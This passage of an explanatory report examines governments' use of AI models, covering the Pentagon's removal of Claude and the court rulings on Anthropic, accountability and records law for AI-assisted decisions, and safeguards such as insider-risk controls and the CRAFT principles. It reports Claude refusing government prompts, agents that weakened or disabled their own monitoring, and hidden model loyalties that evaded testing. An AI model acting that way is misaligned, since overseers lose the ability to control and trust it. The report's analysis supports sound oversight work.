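The department kept using Claude in the meantime. CBS News reported that the military had used it in operations in Iran after Trump's order (cited in Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). A week later, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that his company was still using Claude too (torre.news, *Palantir is still using Anthropic's Claude as Pentagon blacklist plays out*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace it in classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

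This looks reckless if the department really feared, as Michael had written in a memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It is easier to defend if the danger lay in some future version, as the government's lawyers later argued. An office that distrusts a vendor can reasonably keep running a copy it has already tested while it looks for a replacement.

On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent quotes the figure without saying what it is a percentage of. If Michael was counting systems, the last 10% could easily have needed more than 10% of the effort, since people tend to move the simple systems first.

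The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). According to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), the BBC's sources, who included former military staff and contractors, said Claude had still been in active use the week before. The removal therefore finished about a month late. iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, while the headline of Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says that nobody had explained it.

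Accounts differ most about Maven, the Palantir platform that supplies the military with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's summary describes Claude as analysing intelligence through Maven and says the department has *now* had to migrate to other models, which suggests a later switch.

Both could be right if Claude was still used in systems outside Maven, or if Maven changed its default model before every unit stopped using the old one. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). That confirms the switch but not when it happened. Michael and Sankar each had a reason to make it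 sound quick and easy, and a contractor may have seen only part of the system. On Michael's account, Maven switched between mid-March, when Karp was still using Claude, and the summer.

### What made it slow

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and Homeland Security prepared firewall blocks. Lock-in comes from what an organisation has built around a model, and many employees at these agencies were probably just using a chatbot, which an administrator can switch off for everyone at once.

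*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (Reuters, March 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven platform used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology. Prompts written for Claude, Anthropic's model, do not always work as well with another model. Suppose engineers have prompted Claude to sort incoming reports into five categories and return only the category's number. A different model might add a sentence of explanation, and the next program in the chain, which expects a single digit, would fail. That failure is easy to spot, but if the new model sorted borderline reports differently, the change might go unnoticed until an analyst missed one. Engineers therefore have to retest every step, and the Pentagon depends on the contractor, Palantir, to do it.

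The department also had to decide what counted as Anthropic's product. Some contractors sold software that contained Claude, and others had used Claude to write software that ran without it. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing "Anthropic-assisted work product" and were having to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Finding all the code Claude had written could take much longer than replacing the model.

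Any replacement for Claude needed security approval. The department's staff and outside cloud providers tested each new version of Claude before the department used it, and a replacement had to be tested too. If a rival had started from nothing in February and needed 18 months to get a facility clearance, as Anthropic did, it could not have been ready before August 2027. The department finished the switch in about seven months, so presumably the replacements' makers already had much of the necessary approval or officials sped up the process. A government with stricter rules, or with vendors new to classified work, could take longer.

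The evidence that staff habits mattered is thin. The official who told Vincent about working faster with Claude at home was describing the limits of the government's tools as much as a habit. Michael said that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better, and found Grok far faster than both. He was hardly a neutral witness, but it is plausible that people adapt quickly to a model that works well. A less visible loss is their knowledge of where the old model tends to go wrong. An analyst who had learned to double-check Claude's dates has to find out what to double-check in Grok.

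In February Claude was the only frontier model in wide use on the classified networks, so the department had no equal substitute. Michael later called this reliance on a single model a mistake. In mid-February, even an official who was threatening to end the partnership told Axios that there would have to be "an orderly replacement".

A substitute can also fall behind when the original model's developer releases a new one. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and gave government partners access to it. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began deploying it. The agency is part of the Department of War, so one part of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while others were removing an old one.

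Lock-in gives a vendor bargaining power roughly equal to the cost of leaving. If a rival offers a ministry the same service for $50 million a year, and switching would cost $60 million once, then over a three-year contract the present vendor can charge up to $70 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. Anthropic used whatever power it had to keep two restrictions rather than raise its price. The department left anyway, so either its cost of leaving was lower than it looked or it put a high value on the principle. Anthropic also depended on the government, since it told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

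### Would another government find it easier?

The American removal was in some ways an easy case. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Even without his help, the copies of Claude on the department's systems would have kept working, because Anthropic cannot reach or shut down a model once it is on a classified network. A ministry that uses an ordinary cloud service would lose access to the model the same day if the vendor closed its account.

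The United States also has several companies that make frontier models, and each wanted the contract. Most governments have no domestic company at that level. They could replace one American vendor with another, but that would not help in a dispute with the US government.

Few governments are likely to have put a model as deep into their military systems as the Pentagon had with Maven. Ministries that use models mainly to draft letters and summarise documents would probably find it easier to stop, as the British government did when it quickly dropped Redbox.

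Seven months is also a poor estimate of how long the work itself took. The department had a six-month deadline, and organisations rarely finish long before a deadline. It was also fighting a war, which made mistakes more serious, and the courts were still deciding whether its orders were legal. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's order and the designation that Hegseth had announced, though she left the department free to change vendors. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government that chose to leave without a lawsuit or a war might have moved faster, or felt no urgency.

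### Is distrust a legal reason to exclude a vendor?

The department could stop buying Claude without any special reason, but it needed one to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. For the designation, it relied on two statutes with similar wording. Anthropic challenged each in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on the department's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
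| Who might interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Much the same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Is Anthropic such a risk? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
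| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough |

Lin reached her conclusion by ruling out the government's other grounds. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence showed that it could not, because a deployed model doesn't change, the company can't see the department's prompts, and the department decides when to install a new version. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. That left "trust" as the only ground specific to Anthropic, and the government said it had lost trust largely because the company had criticised it in public.

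She thought the law was meant for saboteurs, and that arguing openly about a contract does not make a vendor one. She also thought the official reasons were a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and said they were "very close".

One step in her reasoning is weaker. She points out that the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone in the department complaining of a security risk. But the department began demanding permission for all lawful uses only in autumn 2025, so Anthropic had nothing to refuse before then. The new demand explains why the department might want a different vendor, but not why it treated Anthropic as a possible saboteur.

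In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, paid more attention to how Anthropic trains Claude. The company limits Claude through contracts, which it cannot enforce technically on a classified network, and through training, which affects what the model will do wherever it runs. Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building in restrictions, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute about an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

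The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation in a conversation with a contractor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. But Katsas didn't need to find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything, because he read the 2018 law as satisfied when a vendor has the power to shape the model and there is real doubt about how the model will behave.

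The judges differed partly over whether a limit a vendor announces openly can count as manipulation. Lin thought her statute covered covert acts. The 2018 law is broader, so the two rulings may be compatible on this point. But they can't both be right about why the government acted.

The department's best argument is that it cannot plan an operation around a tool that might refuse. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the department's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Research on planted loyalties also supports the worry about future versions, because outside testers who don't know what to look for can miss a narrow hidden behaviour. This weakens Lin's point that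 the department tests each model before using it.

Anthropic's best answer is that the same concern applies to every vendor. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train dispositions into models that nobody can fully inspect, and the model in Maven would be just as opaque if the department replaced Claude with Grok. If the department wanted a vendor with fewer restrictions, it could have bought from one. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog notes that the department used a rarely invoked statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The ruling may also discourage candour. Anthropic told the department what Claude was not supposed to do, and a vendor that kept quiet about similar limits would have given the department less reason to exclude it.

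Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did meet the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would be a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary presumably omits a "not". She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. According to Vincent, they argue that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that falls out of favour, and that it threatens every defence contractor because Congress gave only this court the power to review such designations. The case was still open in mid-November. A win would make Anthropic eligible for the department's contracts again, but the department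 could still choose other suppliers.

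## Who answers for a decision made with AI advice?

A minister who makes a decision answers for it, whoever gave the advice. If an economist's forecast misleads a finance minister, parliament questions the minister, and the economist usually stays out of public view. The minister is still accountable when the advice comes from an AI model, but parliament, the courts and the voters may have less information to work out what went wrong.

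*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a bargain in which civil servants carry out policies they may dislike and, in return, take little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. Responsibility runs up a chain that ends with elected politicians. This is a "useful fiction", since no minister personally makes every decision in a department. A minister who is not personally at fault may therefore still have to explain a failure, put it right and perhaps resign over it.

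### What accountability needs

In practice, accountability requires a known decision-maker, a record of the advice, reasons that others can question, and someone who can impose consequences. AI advice can weaken each of these.

The decision-maker's name is usually on the document, but it may be unclear how much that person decided. Patsy McGlone's *AQW 45093/22-27* (2026) is a written question to Northern Ireland's Department for Infrastructure about its use of AI. The department replied that its officials remain responsible for policy and advice, and that all written material is reviewed and given final approval. It said it holds no information on individual use of AI, although all its staff have access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Whoever approves a paper there may be unable to tell which judgments the author made and which she accepted from Copilot. In reply to McGlone's *AQW 44967/22-27*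 (2026), the department of Northern Ireland's joint leaders, the First Minister and deputy First Minister, said it had used AI tools to draft and refine briefing materials.

Records matter more when a minister takes advice from a model than from a person, because a model can't testify later about what was said. If an official deletes the chat, there may be no record of the advice.

A model's reasons are hard to question too. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that policymakers should disregard an AI agent's explanations and rely only on transcripts the computer system recorded at the time. A transcript is better evidence of what the model wrote, but it doesn't show why an official accepted the answer.

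Schmitz and Bryson think officials can manage without an explanation of the model's inner workings. If a model highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read the documents and see whether it found the right points. This kind of checking works well for comparing documents but much less well for predicting how voters or a foreign government will react, because officials can't check the prediction until it is too late.

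Nobody can punish a model either. Schmitz and Bryson argue that penalties work on people because people reliably fear losing rank, income or freedom. An operator, however, can change how a model responds to incentives or delete its memory. Withdrawing a faulty model may be sensible, but they compare it to swatting a fly, which does not hold the fly responsible. A government can penalise the vendor by cancelling its contract, but voters cannot remove the vendor.

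### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI can leave nobody to blame. In the traditional picture of responsibility, a person intends something, decides to do it, acts and brings about a result. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this picture can fail for machines that learn, because nobody controls their behaviour closely enough to deserve the blame for it. He called this a responsibility gap.

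*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper about people working with swarms of robots in emergencies, separates three versions of the gap. In the first, the people involved can't explain to others why they made a decision. In the second, citizens get no explanation from public institutions. In the third, nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. A government can address this third version before anyone gets hurt, by giving a named person the time and authority to intervene.

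Other scholars doubt that there is a gap. They argue that moral institutions are flexible enough to deal with the new machines, according to *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021).

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will too easily find somebody to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely control fails, which protects the system.

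One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming human error. The plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter, but they got less attention.

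Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they made bad decisions because they had bad information, for which the designers and managers were largely responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a related worry in medicine, that a doctor who is the last safeguard in a long chain of other people's choices may become the "liability sink" for a diagnostic tool.

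### A minister signs a wrong assessment

Suppose a housing minister signs an assessment that rates the flood risk at a site as low, then approves 2,000 homes there. An official had used an AI model to draft the assessment, and the model relied on an old flood map. The estate floods two winters later.

Several people share responsibility for this error, though none of them intended it. It looks at first like a responsibility gap because the minister had no idea that the map was old, the official didn't notice, and the model's developers had never heard of the site. But these excuses are not equally good, since the minister could have asked who had checked the flood risk. The senior person who chose to use a model for such assessments also shares responsibility, as does whoever decided how long the official would have to check the draft.

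If no reasonable check would have found the mistake, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a well-maintained instrument fails. But the minister would still have to explain the decision to parliament and get help to the residents.

The official is the most likely moral crumple zone, because she was the last person to work on the draft. Whether blaming her is fair depends on what she could have done. If the map's date was on the first page, she had a week to check it and she was free to reject the draft, then she was careless, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse her too easily. If she had 40 minutes to review 90 pages and a manager who counted how often she used AI, disciplining her would leave those conditions in place, and the next official would probably approve another outdated map.

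The term fits the minister less well. She can't control what the model writes, but she can forbid its use for flood assessments or insist on a second check. The term might better fit a minister who took office the week before.

In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), an AI support system limited participants to six, four, two or only one possible intervention. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be. If people judge ministries the same way, an official's lack of alternatives won't by itself draw attention to whoever designed her job.

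### Does the law already assign responsibility?

Schmitz and Bryson reply that a government creates these gaps by the way it designs its systems, so it can avoid them. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they wrongly treat the AI as a responsible party. Officials already defer to rules and precedents when they justify a decision, and nobody blames the rules or precedents. On this view, officials can cite a model's output in the same way and remain just as responsible. Schmitz and Bryson also read the European Union's AI Act as requiring enough oversight to attribute responsibility to particular people and institutions.

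This is a good reply to the claim that nobody answers for such decisions. The housing minister has to answer to parliament whatever software her department used. But it is a weaker reply to Elish, since a law can assign responsibility to the wrong person, as Ben Green warned oversight rules could do. Schmitz and Bryson concede that law and good design make a fair distribution of responsibility possible but do not guarantee it.

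*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* proposes placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure an AI agent, under strict liability, meaning that a victim would not have to prove fault. That would help the flooded residents get compensation, but voters would still need to know what the minister read and what she asked to judge whether she had been careless.

### Are prompts official records?

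In Britain, freedom of information law usually covers AI prompts and output when staff use the tool for work. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates freedom of information in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, prompts and output count as recorded information if the tool keeps them, and staff must search the tool when a request covers them. Staff should also transfer official material to the organisation's records system. An authority can't withhold an AI answer merely because it is wrong.

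The material a requester receives can depend on how the request defines "official". When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused to release Peter Kyle's entire ChatGPT history, it said it considered that it held only what related to its own role or functions. On the day of one such refusal, it received a narrower request for prompts Kyle had made in his capacity as secretary of state. It disclosed them a month later, according to the department's *FOI2025-00120* (2025).

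Broader requests have been less successful. In spring 2025 somebody asked for chatbot records from all government ministers, along with related policies and emails. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused because the search would take more than 24 hours of work and so exceed the £600 cost limit. In reply to another request, the department said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. Even if that is true, it leaves open who decides whether a chat on a minister's own phone was official, and what happens if the minister has deleted it.

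American records law depends on where the user works. The Federal Records Act applies to agencies, and the National Archives issued advice on AI in a memo dated 21 August 2026, according to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a prompt is likely to be a record if an agency has saved it in its own systems and staff have circulated it or used it for more than personal convenience. Research that an employee never uses is probably not a record. An agency also does not necessarily "receive" text that is stored only on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers.

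This is hard to apply to an official who acts on an answer without saving it. Relying on material in a decision is one of the factors that make it a record, but the National Archives lists prompts and answers as likely records only when somebody has saved them in an agency system. Agencies can also destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If a prompt counts as intermediary, staff can lawfully delete the best evidence of what the model contributed once the finished report is on file.

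The president's official papers come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after Watergate and which gives the United States ownership of them. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Act unconstitutional and said the president need not comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

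The next day the White House counsel issued new instructions to staff in *Records Retention Policy After Office of Legal Counsel Finding* (Warrington, 2026). They were to keep emails and documents, but to keep text messages only when these were the sole record of a decision or contained unique information. Warrington compared texting to speech. His memo doesn't mention AI, so staff would have to guess whether a chatbot conversation is more like a document or a text message.

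Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that Judge John Bates ruled on 20 May that the White House must keep following the Act. The administration appealed, and *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) describes sceptical questioning by the appeals judges in October. No ruling had been reported by early November. If the administration wins, Trump could decide whether anybody sees any record that may exist of what he asked Grok.

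### The Irish rule

According to Hosford (2026), Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but are still forbidden to generate answers with them to questions from the media or from TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament. In August 2026 government departments denied using AI to answer such questions, as reported in Hosford's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*.

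The rule goes back to guidance that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre issued in June 2023. The centre recommended against using generative AI to answer parliamentary questions or letters from the public, or to help draft policy, according to a minister's written answer published by the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2025). But separate guidelines for the public service accept AI-written drafts of reports, according to The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports*.

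This makes some sense. Parliament asks questions to check what the government knows, so somebody in the department should have to find out. But an official could read an AI summary of the file and type the answer herself, and any omission in the summary would carry over into her answer. A department that doesn't track individual use of AI, like the one in Northern Ireland, would also struggle to prove that its staff had obeyed such a rule.

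### Disclosure and confidentiality

In written answers to a journalist about President Lee's post, Bryson said it is always important to say where knowledge comes from, so that people can check the sources and the interpretation. She tries to set an example, and when she showed an AI-generated image in a talk, her slide also named the system and gave her prompt. She thinks leaders and experts should always try to do the same. She also said there is no simple way to monitor whether a leader uses AI well, so powerful people need to be part of a network that holds them to account.

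How much a government would give away depends on what it discloses.

| Disclosure | What outsiders can check | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| That staff used AI | Whether the office followed its own rules | Very little |
| The model and the sources it cited | Whether the sources support the claim | Which vendor the office uses |
| The full prompt and answer | Whether the question was slanted | What the government is considering, and what the leader didn't know |

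The usual argument for confidentiality is that advisers speak more frankly in private. Warrington argued that keeping every text message would discourage candid advice, and the administration made a similar argument in court. Publishing a model's answer won't make its later answers less frank, but the person asking does need some privacy. A prime minister may want to ask how a pension scheme works, or what would happen if she broke a promise to her coalition partner. If she expects to read the question in a newspaper, she may stop asking or, worse, ask on a private phone.

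Prompts can also reveal secrets, and Bryson warned that leaders dealing with national security must think about espionage. That risk is a good reason to delay publishing such prompts and an even better reason not to type them into a public chatbot.

Governments can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the prompts but delaying publication. The strongest reason to keep them may be that successors need them. John Bellinger, a legal adviser to George W. Bush's National Security Council, said that he and his colleagues sometimes requested Bill Clinton's papers to find out what Clinton had discussed with foreign leaders (NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026)). A future government might want to know whether a predecessor's assessment of an ally came from an ambassador or a chatbot. Keeping prompts could still make some users cautious, because a court or legislature may demand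 them, but probably much less cautious than immediate publication would.

### Does citing a chatbot add accountability?

President Lee was more open than most leaders. He named Gemini and posted its answer, which was a start by Bryson's standard, but readers also needed the prompt. Bryson said that when she can't easily get what she wants from one model, she tries several independent ones, preferably from different countries. Lee would have given better evidence if he had published answers from several models, including any that contradicted him.

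A simple way to tell whether a leader is borrowing a chatbot's authority is to delete its name and see whether the statement is still as persuasive. The laws listed in Lee's post support his legal claim equally well without Gemini. But attributing the charge of sophistry to Gemini can make it look like a neutral verdict, when from the president alone it would be a politician's insult to his critics.

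A leader who quotes an attorney general also relies on someone else's authority, but parliament can question the attorney general. Lim argues that a chatbot's answer cannot make a political decision legitimate or relieve a leader of accountability for it, and that legitimacy should come from reasons the public can examine. Lee did not try to pass on that accountability, and nobody suggested that Google should be held accountable for who attends his Cabinet.

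The response to his post may discourage other leaders from being as open. According to Lim, people widely mocked the president's method rather than the policy. Trump and Burnham's office disclosed far less, which gave their critics less to attack. Few leaders are likely to disclose their prompts unless the law requires it.

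## How can a government use a system it does not trust?

A government can sensibly use a model it distrusts when a mistake would do little harm, or when staff would catch most of the serious mistakes. A simple calculation can help identify which uses meet that condition and what each safeguard has to achieve.

### When does use pay?

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to ask a model for advice on a certain kind of question. Let *G* be the gain from good advice over deciding without the model, and *p* the chance that the advice is wrong. *L* is the loss if staff act on wrong advice, *d* is the share of errors they catch, and *c* is the cost of checking. If staff who catch an error simply decide without the model, the expected value of using it is

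(1 − *p*)*G* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

Say good advice is worth 1, the model is wrong 5% of the time, and an uncaught error costs 30.

| How the ministry uses the model | *d* | *c* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Checks that catch most errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.45 |
| Checks that miss most errors | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.45 |

Deciding without the model is worth 0, so the model is worth using only with the good checks. With these numbers, staff have to catch more than half of the model's errors to make it worthwhile. Using the model with bad checks is still slightly better than using it with none, so a ministry that compared only those two options would conclude that its checks were working and keep a model it should drop.

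When the stakes are high, a good average record is not enough to justify relying on a system, because one wrong answer can outweigh many right ones. Suppose a ministry gains 1 point from each right answer and loses 30 from a wrong one. If 19 out of 20 answers are right, it still has a net loss of 11 points.

An average catch rate can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 answers contain five errors. Four are wrong dates that would each cause a loss of 5, and staff catch them all. The fifth is an omission that causes a loss of 130, and staff miss it. The average loss per error is still 30 and the catch rate is still 80%, a combination that looked safe in the table. But the omission adds a loss of 1.3 per answer, so the value is 0.95 − 1.3 − 0.2 = −0.55, the same as with no checking. This pattern is plausible because people checking AI output tend to spot a wrong digit more easily than an error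 that takes expertise to recognize.

A leader's office will rarely know these numbers. It can estimate *p* for routine questions by recording how the system's answers turn out, but a crisis may be the first of its kind, with no past results to estimate from.

### Checking the answer

Checking the original sources raises *d*, especially for invented references and wrong figures. It is poor at catching omissions and slant, so AlgorithmWatch wants reviewers to ask whose choices an answer reflects as well as whether it is accurate.

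The office can lower *p* with almost no effort by wording its question neutrally, leaving out who is asking and which answer they hope for. Asking the model to be neutral is a weaker measure, since the emails from two German politicians' offices in AlgorithmWatch's test both asked for evidence and got opposite answers. Leaving out context can also make an answer less useful, because a model can't say much about pension law without knowing the country.

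AlgorithmWatch supports trying several prompts for each task, as Germany's federal guidelines recommend. In Britain, the Government Digital Service's draft staff guidance of September 2026, *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, told officials to use as few prompts as possible to save energy. Yet the same page warned that asking a question again may produce a different answer. One prompt is probably enough for a routine letter, but saving energy is not a good reason to rely on a single answer to a constitutional question.

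Comparing several models raises *d* only by exposing errors they don't share. If a second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, comparing the two can catch at most 40%, which is below the break-even point in the example. Some overlap is likely because developers train on much of the same text. Choosing models from different countries may reduce the overlap, though a foreign model can have its own slant. When two models disagree, someone still has to find out which one is right.

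Staff can also reach their own view first. An analyst who writes down what a decision depends on before she opens the model's answer is more likely to notice what that answer leaves out. However, she has to do much of the work that the model was supposed to save. Under a deadline she may write two token lines, and if she becomes attached to her own view she may reject a better one. Bad advice can also still sway people who have committed to an answer. The West Point cadets gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, and some still switched to a wrong one.

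### Treating the model as an insider

These checks work best when a model only gives advice. If it can also send messages, change files or run code, an office needs to limit the damage the model can do, which means lowering *L*.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes treating models the way companies treat powerful employees. Even a well-meaning employee with access to important systems can be dangerous, because anyone can make a mistake or be compromised. Companies already verify these employees' identities, limit their privileges and log what they do.

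Nadella wants the controls outside the model. He is applying a rule that security engineers have known since the 1970s: software should not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. For example, if a model summarises tax files, ordinary software should block it from emailing them, because the model might not follow a prompt that forbids it. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring could do so only because they had access to it.

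He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. He calls for a tamper-proof record of every meaningful action, continuous testing that includes attacks and failures, and prompt disclosure when something goes wrong. In his view, no important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should verify its own work. He recommends having models test one another, but warns that this can leave one opaque model monitoring another, which he calls "nested black boxes".

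The comparison with an insider suits an AI agent better than a chatbot on a president's phone, which may have no permissions to take away and can do harm only through the person who believes it. Unlike a human insider, who works in one office and has a job to lose, the same model can advise every ministry at once, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it.

Fourie and colleagues, in their principles for policymakers, call it a category error to understand models in human terms. They instead compare a model to a calculator that returns plausible text rather than an exact number. The comparison works well for a model that invents a statistic, but it is less useful for an agent that disables its monitor, because people don't need to plan security around how a calculator behaves.

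Microsoft sells software that surrounds other companies' models, so Nadella has an interest in persuading customers that safety comes from the surrounding system. But he is right that an office can check a permission setting far more easily than a model's aims.

### Testing, contracts and a way out

Outside testing gives an office an estimate of *p* and sometimes a reason to choose another model. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget director, requires federal agencies to test the most consequential uses before deployment. An agency that can't inspect the model must query it and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

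Questioning a model can reveal its ordinary error rate, but that kind of test failed to detect a narrow hidden loyalty when the questioner didn't know whom the model favoured. A vendor that is given the test data might also train the model on the questions, which would make it look better than it is. Vought recognises this problem elsewhere in the memo. A ministry could reduce the risk by withholding some of its old cases from the vendor, and it would need to test the model again after every update.

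Governments can also test models before anyone buys them. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), President Trump has signed an order encouraging developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release. The review is voluntary, and because the order concerns security, a good result would give little indication of how often a model gets pension law wrong.

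Contract terms can keep *p* from changing after a ministry has measured it, and can reduce the damage from a sudden withdrawal. In his June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, published by the White House, Trump requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without government approval. The approval requirement can delay urgent repairs, because a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault must wait for permission before fixing the model. Contract terms also cannot remove a fault that the model acquired in training.

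Trump also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, but allows exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. These exceptions are realistic because the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. Threatening to end a contract puts little pressure on a company if the agency can't work without its product.

If staff lose the ability to work without the model, using it also appears more worthwhile. *G* measures how much better good advice is than deciding without the model, so if unaided decisions become worse by 1, *G* rises from 1 to 2. The badly checked use in the table, worth −0.45 before, then appears to be worth about +0.5, though neither the model nor the checks have improved.

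An office could guard against this by writing, say, one briefing in ten without AI. That would keep staff in practice and give the office work to compare with the model's. The exercise fails if managers reserve it for the easiest briefings or cancel it whenever the office is busy.

### The CRAFT principles

In July 2026, Fourie and colleagues at Stellenbosch University in South Africa published the CRAFT principles: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The principles apply when policymakers use a model to collect, interpret or combine information, or to draft policy.

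Control means deciding what the model is for, choosing the model, data and infrastructure instead of accepting a vendor's defaults, and staying able to work without the model. Rigour means treating output as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources and an expert has tested it. Accountability means naming one person to answer for each decision the model contributed to.

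Fairness concerns errors that an average hides. Developers train many commercial models mostly on text from a few countries and languages, so a model can be accurate overall but much less accurate about the people a policy affects. In the calculation, *p* may be higher for a rural minority than for people in the capital, and officials in the capital may be the only people checking the model's output. At each stage, policymakers should ask who is missing and look for evidence outside the model.

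Fourie and colleagues' transparency rule requires more disclosure as the model's role grows from correcting grammar to contributing substance. Following it, they disclose that a model helped collect and combine their sources, criticised parts of the document and wrote the first draft of the table summarising the principles. They say they verified every factual claim.

They also argue that the principles depend on one another. Naming a responsible person achieves little unless that person controls the work and somebody has checked it, and disclosure makes a policy more legitimate only if the other four principles are in place. This is a sensible warning to a government that only labels its documents "AI-assisted". However, CRAFT does not specify how many sources to open, how long a check should take, or when to stop using a model.

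### What do the American and British rules require?

| Rules | Main requirements | Whom they bind | Do they cover the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Control, checking, a named person, fair representation, disclosure | Nobody | A leader could adopt them |
| Vought's memo | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, oversight and appeals for "high-impact" uses | US federal agencies, including the president's executive office, but not national security systems | No mention of the president's own use |
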